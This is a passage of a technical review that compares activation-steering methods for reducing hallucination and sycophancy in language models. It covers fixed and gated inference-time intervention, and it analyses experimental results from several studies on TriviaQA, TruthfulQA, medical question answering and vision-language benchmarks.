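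The comparison has a weakness, however, because Simhi and colleagues computed a separate direction for each kind of error. For missing answers, they compared wrong answers to questions the model could not answer with right answers to questions it could. The resulting direction may largely represent how familiar a question is, so moving along it might do little even if the model knew the fact. Applying both directions to both groups would show whether the shift does little because the model lacks the fact or because the direction is unsuitable.

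Steering corrected 5 to 7% of the "missing" answers. The model may have stored some of these facts without stating them in any of six attempts, or the shift may have moved its guesses towards more common answers.

More important for practical use is how many errors fall into each group. Take Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. It knew 66.0% of the answers and got 5.2% of those wrong with the most natural prompts, which makes 3.4% of all questions. It lacked the answer to another 30.6%. If the model stays wrong on all of these, only about a tenth of its errors concern answers it knows:

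$$\frac{0.660 \times 0.052}{0.660 \times 0.052 + 0.306} \approx 0.10$$

The same calculation gives about a twentieth on Natural Questions. Correcting a sixth of such a small group would raise overall accuracy on TriviaQA by about half a percentage point. The table also leaves out any right answers that the shift may have made wrong.

A model can also get a known answer wrong without showing signs of doubt. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the first token of the answer. On average, 9 to 43% of these errors had high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure. High-certainty errors also occurred in instruction-trained models and in Gemma-2-27B. A model that declines whenever it is unsure would still make these errors, although it has the right answer.

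### An experiment with no corrections

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *Detection Without Correction*. They tested seven models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 TriviaQA questions. They steered each model at six strengths, and steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 settings.

Roy and colleagues shifted the residual stream in one layer and only at the last token of the prompt, whereas ITI shifts dozens of heads at every token of the answer. They shifted it by at most three standard deviations, compared with 15 for ITI. Three of their six strengths were negative, so half of the 42 settings pushed the activations in the opposite direction.

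The models also differed in how many of their errors could have been corrected. GPT-2 Small answered 13% of the questions correctly and Pythia-160M under 10%, so most of their errors were probably due to missing facts. Qwen2.5-7B answered 64% correctly and made about 180 errors. Roy and colleagues did not separate the errors due to missing facts from the rest, but at the rates found in *HACK*, one would expect at least a few corrections.

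A correction rate of exactly zero is hard to believe even for a useless direction, because a disturbance large enough to change answers should occasionally make a wrong one right. Roy and colleagues also report no corrections when the models chose their words with some randomness. Even without steering, asking again should have produced a few right answers in that case, as the sampling tests show. Either the shift left almost every answer unchanged or something went wrong in the measurement. The experiment is good evidence that a weak shift at one point does not correct trivia answers, but it is poor evidence about ITI.

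The detection results are more informative. Roy and colleagues compared their probes with the average probability that the model gave to its own answer. They scored each method by how well it separated wrong answers from right ones, with 0.5 as chance. According to the paper's table, the probe scored 0.660 on Pythia-6.9B and 0.671 on Qwen2.5-7B, while the average probability scored 0.761 and 0.752. (The paper's text gives larger differences.) Unlike the average probability, a probe can be read before the model writes anything, but in these models it predicted errors only modestly well. Because right and wrong answers overlap this much, the difference between their means is likely to be a weak steering vector too.

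### When the answer is in the prompt

A constant vector is better suited to correcting hallucinations that contradict a supplied text, because the prompt contains the answer. The shift only has to make the model rely more on the passage than on what it learned in training, and the same shift can do this for every question.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested this on four instruction-trained models. In one example, the question is who won the 1994 American college basketball championship. The Arkansas Razorbacks did, but an altered passage names the Duke Blue Devils, and the model should answer "Duke". They fitted the steering vectors on 256 examples. They included questions without a passage, paired with their original answers, so that the vectors would not simply suppress what the model remembers.

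They then tested the models with an altered passage, with no passage, and with a passage on a related topic that does not answer the question, such as a sentence about who won in 1996. With the altered passage, the right answer is the one in the passage. In the other two cases, it is the original answer, which the model has to recall. The table shows accuracy before and after steering along the mean difference.

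| Model | Altered passage | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

With an altered passage, accuracy rose by 10 to 25 points. Without a passage, it changed little, so the models could still answer from memory. But with an irrelevant passage, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points, and three of the four models now got almost every question wrong. The other four methods that Goyal and Daumé tested, including a probe direction, produced the same pattern of gains and losses.

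A constant vector produces both the gains and the losses because it pushes the model towards the passage whether or not the passage deserves trust on that question. A test with only useful passages would have missed the losses, and so would the usual check on general abilities. Steering along the mean difference changed accuracy on MMLU and school math problems by at most seven points.

Systems that search for documents and add them to the prompt often retrieve irrelevant or outdated ones. A shift towards the prompt would make a model more faithful to good documents and easier to mislead with bad ones. Goyal and Daumé's test gives the model credit for following a false passage, so the gain is in faithfulness, not factual accuracy.

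These experiments also differ from ITI, because Goyal and Daumé shifted one layer at one token position. Still, their vectors had large effects, unlike those of Roy and colleagues. A shift at a single point can evidently change which source a model relies on, even if it does not help the model recall forgotten trivia.

### Other knowledge tests and larger models

Li and colleagues found that ITI slightly improved LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU. Miao and colleagues, who used ITI as a baseline for CORAL, got the opposite result on three later chat models. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy with few-shot prompts, before and after adding ITI.

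| Test | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.34% → 59.02% | 73.19% → 70.42% | 50.84% → 48.91% |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.71% → 66.69% | 84.68% → 78.61% | 70.52% → 63.80% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 81.23% → 74.43% | 77.56% → 71.07% | 76.43% → 70.03% |
| Math-MC | 44.89% → 27.55% | 56.78% → 34.85% | 39.95% → 24.52% |
| RACE (reading) | 61.43% → 61.45% | 58.37% → 58.34% | 55.67% → 55.63% |

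ITI left the RACE score unchanged and lowered the others, with the largest losses on mathematics. This may be partly because of how Miao and colleagues tuned it. They chose the steering strength that best matched the model's confidence to its accuracy, rather than the one that gave the most right answers. The smallest strength they tried was 0.5, so the options did not include leaving the model unsteered.

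Accuracy with ITI is also the same percentage of few-shot accuracy in all three models, at 96.2% on MMLU, 91.6% on HellaSwag and 61.4% on Math-MC. Separate measurements on three models would be very unlikely to agree so closely. Until someone reproduces these results, they are weak evidence that ITI harms knowledge.

Miao and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the DeepSeek model's 960 attention heads to predict how far the model's probability for an answer was from what it should be. No probe was a good predictor. The best 48 heads accounted for only 15.8% of the total predictive signal, and it took 526 heads to reach 80%. If errors on knowledge questions are this diffuse, shifting a few dozen heads can affect only a small part of what distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

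Researchers have mostly tested ITI against hallucination on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. *FineSteer* (2026), for example, compares its method with ITI on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Results for much larger models would be useful because a larger model stores more facts, so it could have more hidden answers to bring out, or fewer errors that a shift can correct.

The closest evidence is about DoLa, which, like ITI, is meant to make a model more truthful as it generates text, but works on token probabilities. It compares the last layer's probabilities with those from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models with up to 72 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA's multiple-choice track.

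DoLa raised the score of the original LLaMA-7B from 26% to 32% and Pythia-6.9B's from 23% to 26%. It did not change the scores of Llama 3 8B or 70B, and it lowered Llama 2 70B's from 37% to 34% and Qwen 2 72B's from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that DoLa relies on a false assumption about how facts emerge from layer to layer. That problem does not necessarily apply to ITI, but ITI's first large gains were also on LLaMA-7B and models trained from it, so they may not predict its effect on a current model ten times the size.

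## Steering only when an error is likely

ITI applies the same shift to every question, including those the model would have answered correctly without it. Conditional steering makes some part of the shift depend on the question or on what the model has written so far. If $q$ stands for that context, the general form is

$$h' = h + g(q)\,\alpha(q)\,v(q) \quad \text{in the heads } R(q)$$

The gate $g$ is 1 when the method steers and 0 when it doesn't. The strength $\alpha$, the direction $v$ and the set of heads $R$ can also vary with the context. In ITI the gate is always 1 and the other three are constant.

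### Corrections and losses

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A fixed shift corrects 15 of the 40 errors but makes 10 of the 60 right answers wrong, so the score rises only to 65. With a perfect error detector, the method would steer only on the 40 errors, and the score would be 75.

Real detectors make mistakes. Suppose one flags a share $a$ of the errors and leaves alone the same share of the right answers. If the shift works equally well whether or not the detector is right, the net gain is

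$$15a - 10(1-a)$$

At 70% accuracy this gives 10.5 corrections and 3 losses, for a score of 67.5. At 60% it gives 9 corrections and 4 losses, no better than steering every time. In general, if a fixed shift makes $c$ corrections and $l$ losses, a gate whose detector has accuracy $a$ beats constant steering when $a > c/(c+l)$ and beats no steering when $a > l/(c+l)$. If the shift spoiled only 3 right answers instead of 10, the detector would have to be more than 83% accurate to beat constant steering.

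This estimate is probably optimistic. A shift is most likely to spoil the answers the model was least sure of, and a detector is likely to flag those too.

Steering can worsen more answers than it improves. In one setting in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, it improved the outcome on 3 of 256 problems and worsened it on 7, so a gate that decides when to steer would need over 70% accuracy to beat leaving the model alone. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) also found that steering corrected some reasoning errors but spoiled some right answers. To address this, it uses a classifier that predicts from the prompt's activations whether the model will fail. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the classifier rated a random failure as more likely to fail than a random success 83% of the time.

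### Predicting an error from the prompt

Simhi and colleagues developed a method for deciding when to steer Llama-2-7B and tested it on questions whose answers the model knew. For each part of each layer, they trained a classifier to predict from the activation just before the answer whether the model was about to answer incorrectly. Their dynamic method shifts a part's activation only if that part's classifier was at least about 65% accurate on validation data and predicts an error on the current question.

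The gate helped most in the residual stream, where a fixed shift had ruined the model's text. In the closed-book setting, the dynamic method raised the share of correct answers from 49.4% to 62.2%, more than any fixed shift in the same comparison. The gate made little difference when steering whole attention layers, where the dynamic method got 55.6% of answers right and the fixed shift got 57.0%.

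The open-book classifiers for the residual stream must also have triggered steering on text that contained no answer to correct. Without steering, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 8.4. It was 8.5 when the closed-book classifiers decided when to steer, but 59 when the open-book ones did.

The trends were weaker when Simhi and colleagues weighted the results to match the mix of right and wrong answers in the full data, instead of the test's even split.

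The evidence is mixed on CAST, a method that steers only when a prompt's activations resemble a stored pattern. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tested it on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. CAST was usually the most effective setting against hallucination, and it had fewer side effects on other behaviours than steering that was equally unrestricted but applied to every prompt. But in *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025), CAST lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's true\*informative score on TruthfulQA from 66.5% to 58.3%.

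Cheng and colleagues suggest that one can often tell from a prompt whether a request is harmful, but seldom whether the answer will be false. When they applied truth probes to TruthfulQA questions without answers, the estimated probabilities of truth clustered between 0.3 and 0.5. This narrow range makes it hard to separate questions the model will answer correctly from those it won't.

### A gate for medical questions

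A prompt can be a better guide when the user causes the error. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a user contradicts a patient's record. They steered two Google models, MedGemma-1.5-4B and Gemma-3-12B, against both hallucination and sycophancy.

They used 140 training pairs for each behaviour. Both halves of a pair contain the same record and question, but one ends with an answer faithful to the record and the other with an answer that gives in. In one pair, the record lists an allergy to Percocet, and one ending rejects the claim that the patient is allergic to naproxen while the other accepts it.

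Tripathi and colleagues ranked the attention heads by probe accuracy, as in ITI, and took the top 48 for hallucination and the top 24 for sycophancy. To check that each head affected the output, they removed each in turn and kept only those whose removal lowered the score for the behaviour.

While the model runs, two detectors read the user's latest message. One estimates whether it contains a false claim, the other whether it applies pressure, and each returns a number $s$ between 0 and 1. For each behaviour, the shift to a selected head is

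$$\alpha\, s\, \rho(t)\, \sigma\, v$$

Here $\alpha$, $\sigma$ and $v$ play the same roles as in ITI, and $\rho(t)$ fades the shift after the first few tokens.

The test used 200 reconstructed hospital discharge summaries. For each one, a simulated user asked a neutral question and then insisted on a false answer four times, with growing force. Each model went through 600 such sequences.

| Model | Steered model held out longer | Steered model gave in sooner |
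|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 551 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 487 | 48 |

Without steering, MedGemma gave in at some point in 570 of the 600 sequences, so this is a large improvement. Another AI model judged the answers. Three medical AI researchers also compared 18 pairs of answers without knowing their source, and they agreed on the better one every time.

The comparison is between gated steering and no steering, so it does not isolate the effect of the gate. The hallucinations it covers are also unusually favourable to steering, because the right answer is in the prompt and the errors share an obvious cause. By contrast, *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) detected medical hallucinations from activations but could not reduce them, either by steering selected neurons or by moving activations along the mean difference. Roy and colleagues likewise detected some trivia errors but corrected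 none.

On ordinary questions, the hallucination gate opened about 4% of the time and the sycophancy gate about 2%. On held-out messages, the hallucination detector ranked a random message with a false claim above a random one without 74% of the time for MedGemma and 81% for Gemma. The figures for detecting pressure were 94% and 84%.

A harder case is a user who objects for good reason. Tripathi and colleagues put a wrong answer in the model's previous turn and had the user ask it to check the record again. MedGemma's hallucination gate opened almost fully, at an average of 0.99, although the user had made no false claim. The detector seems to respond partly to a user saying "you are wrong", whether or not that is true. Still, in 100 such conversations, MedGemma rejected correct information from the record only twice, and Gemma never did.

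### Checking the answer while the model writes it

Cheng and colleagues instead read activations after each token of the answer. They average the outputs of truth probes on 24 attention heads to estimate the probability $p$ that the answer is going wrong. If $p$ exceeds a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5, the program deletes the last ten tokens and the model rewrites them with a shift of strength $\alpha p$. The shift continues for the rest of the answer.

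Deleting tokens matters because a model that has already written "seven years of bad" can hardly finish the sentence truthfully. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA.

| Method | True\*informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5% | 33.4% |
| ITI, every answer | 76.1% | 38.3% |
| Gate reads only the question | 72.6% | 41.9% |
| Gate reads the answer, no deletion | 62.1% | 35.0% |
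| Deletion, constant strength | 82.1% | 43.0% |
| Deletion, strength follows $p$ | 80.6% | 48.7% |

Without deletion, the true\*informative score was lower than with no steering. Varying the strength improved the multiple-choice score but slightly lowered the score for written answers.

Almost all of the improvement over ITI in written answers came from informativeness. About 94% of answers were truthful with either method, but the full method raised the share of informative answers from 80.6% to 85.8%, which fits the idea that a gate prevents needless caution. Another version, which steers along the mean difference instead of the probe weights, had a still higher true\*informative score, at 83.9%.

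Whether the gate is selective is less clear. Before the model has written anything, a probability of truth between 0.3 and 0.5 means a $p$ between 0.5 and 0.7, which is at or above the threshold, so the gate may open near the start of most answers. When Cheng and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.6, the true\*informative score fell sharply. They suggest that too much steering caused the drop, but a higher threshold makes steering rarer, so missed errors are a likelier cause.

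### Choosing among several answers

*LITO* (2024) has the model answer each question five times, using ITI at five increasing strengths. Once the answers are finished, a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, takes the average last-layer activation of each answer and predicts which answers are correct. Among those predicted to be correct, LITO returns the one to which the model gave the highest probability. If the network predicts that none are correct, LITO returns "I have no comment".

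This design can use a different steering strength for each question, which makes sense because the strengths that produced a correct answer varied between questions. For some questions, such as which flag is red with a gold star, no strength worked.

LITO's main score is the geometric mean of accuracy and truthfulness:

$$\mathrm{TA} = \sqrt{\text{share right} \times \text{share right or declined}}$$

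Declining to answer can raise this score considerably. A model that gets 30% right and never declines scores 30%. If it declines half of the questions it would have got wrong, it scores 44% without answering any more questions correctly.

The results below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The best fixed strength is the one that scored highest on the test itself. The confidence rule picks the most probable of the five answers but declines to answer if that answer's probability is too low.

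| Test | No steering | Best fixed strength | Confidence rule | LITO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.2 | 31.7 | 33.5 | 38.8 |
| SciQ (science) | 65.4 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| TriviaQA | 70.0 | 70.7 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 49.9 | 49.4 | 49.6 |

The gain is clearest on Natural Questions, where the model most often lacks the answer and declining to answer helps most. *LITO* states that the method trades some accuracy for greater truthfulness.

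The network that selects the answers was 66.5 to 75.2% accurate, depending on the test. Its 71.9% on Natural Questions is at best slightly better than rejecting every answer, which would have been at least 68% accurate. This is because at most 31.7% of the answers were right at any strength, since the TA score is never lower than the share of right answers.

### Choosing heads and directions for each question

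Other methods steer on every question but vary how they do it. In *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one network to choose the heads and another to adjust the direction.

The first network learns to predict how well each head would separate true from false answers to the current question. Its training target for a head is

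$$\frac{\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert^2}{\sigma^+ + \sigma^- + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations for the true and false answers to a question, $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ measure how much the activations vary within each group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method shifts the 48 heads with the highest predicted values, and shifts higher-ranked heads more strongly. REAL, by contrast, uses the same heads for every question.

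The second network takes a head's mean difference and the current activation, and outputs a new direction. Liao and colleagues train it to output directions that raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones, and of the best reference answer relative to other true ones.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the true\*informative score rose from 62.0% to 85.1%, compared with 69.0% for ITI. Only 36 of the 817 answers were of the "I have no comment" kind, so caution does not explain the gain. Most of the gain came from adjusting the direction, which alone gave 83.3%, while choosing only the heads gave 74.2%. Even random heads gave 65.8% when the mean difference was used as the direction.

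The second network learns directly from TruthfulQA's answers, so it could also pick up shortcuts in the benchmark's wording. Liao and colleagues tested on questions left out of training, but the same shortcuts would work on those too.

*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler scheme for models that answer questions about images. The method sorts training questions into four clusters by meaning and computes a mean difference between right and wrong answers for each. For a new question, it finds the cluster with the most similar wording and steers along that cluster's direction. It has no detector and steers on every question. It also adds a second, constant vector, computed from clear and noisy images, to make the model rely more on the image.

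The method improved both models tested, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, which have about 7 billion parameters each. On yes-no questions about the presence, number, position and colour of objects, LLaVA's total rose from 565 to 660 out of 800 and Qwen-VL's from 587 to 633. In these tests, choosing a direction for each question worked better than merging the four directions into one, which gave smaller gains and made Qwen-VL worse on position questions than it was without steering.

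When LLaVA described images freely, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.0% to 30.8%. Choosing a direction probably didn't cause this drop, because the method chooses based on the wording of the request. If every image comes with the same request for a description, every caption gets the same direction.

### What the gate adds

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) changes only the gate and keeps the direction, layer and strength fixed. It measures risk by how far LLaVA-1.5's activation points away from a direction linked to seeing the image, and steers when the risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that about 20% of the states behind correct answers would also exceed it.

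Their improved gate lowers the threshold when the model was uncertain about the previous token. A lower threshold also means more steering, so they compared the gate with a constant threshold that steers equally often.

| Gate | Captions with an absent object | Absent objects among those mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.0% | 15.3% |
| Constant threshold | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Constant threshold, steering as often as the improved gate | 30.5% | 14.0% |
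| Threshold follows uncertainty | 29.0% | 13.6% |

The share of captions containing hallucinations fell from 32.0% to 29.0%. Half of that drop came from steering more often, and the other 1.5 points, or three captions in 200, came from better timing.

The improved gate was open at 58% of the tokens. Only about 15% of the objects LLaVA mentioned without steering were absent from the image, and most words in a caption don't name objects at all. The gate must therefore have steered mostly at tokens that were not errors. It worked anyway, perhaps because the shift did little harm at those tokens.

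Huang cautions that shorter captions can contain fewer false objects simply because they mention fewer objects. A fair test should therefore also report caption length and the number of correct objects.

### Unfamiliar questions

A detector can fail on new kinds of questions even if the direction still works. Cheng and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA probes and directions to other tests without retraining. The multiple-choice score rose from 49.5% to 59.3% on Natural Questions and from 61.2% to 67.6% on TriviaQA. ITI, which steers on every question, reached 56.5% and 66.5%, so most of this gain did not require a detector.

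Liao and colleagues' method improved performance on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice track by 24.2 percentage points, but most of that gain did not transfer to other datasets. When trained on TruthfulQA, the method gained 5.2 points on Natural Questions and 3.7 on TriviaQA. When trained on one of those two datasets and tested on a different dataset, it gained 6.2 to 8.8 points.

In both studies the model chose among supplied answers, so these results do not show whether it would write fewer falsehoods on unfamiliar questions. *LITO* tested transfer with answers the model wrote itself. A selector trained on TriviaQA did almost as well on other tests as one trained for them, while a selector trained on TruthfulQA transferred poorly, possibly because general trivia covers more of the material in the other tests.

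Yin and colleagues tested their directions on two more sets of image questions. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 52.8% to 62.3% on school science and from 43.4% to 56.0% on questions about people and places. Qwen-VL's accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 4.0 points, respectively.

Results can also vary with the model and the metric. When Liao and colleagues ran LITO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a baseline, 84.6% of the model's TruthfulQA answers were truthful, up from 69.5% without steering. But the share of informative answers fell from 89.2% to 62.3%, and the true\*informative score from 62.0% to 52.6%.
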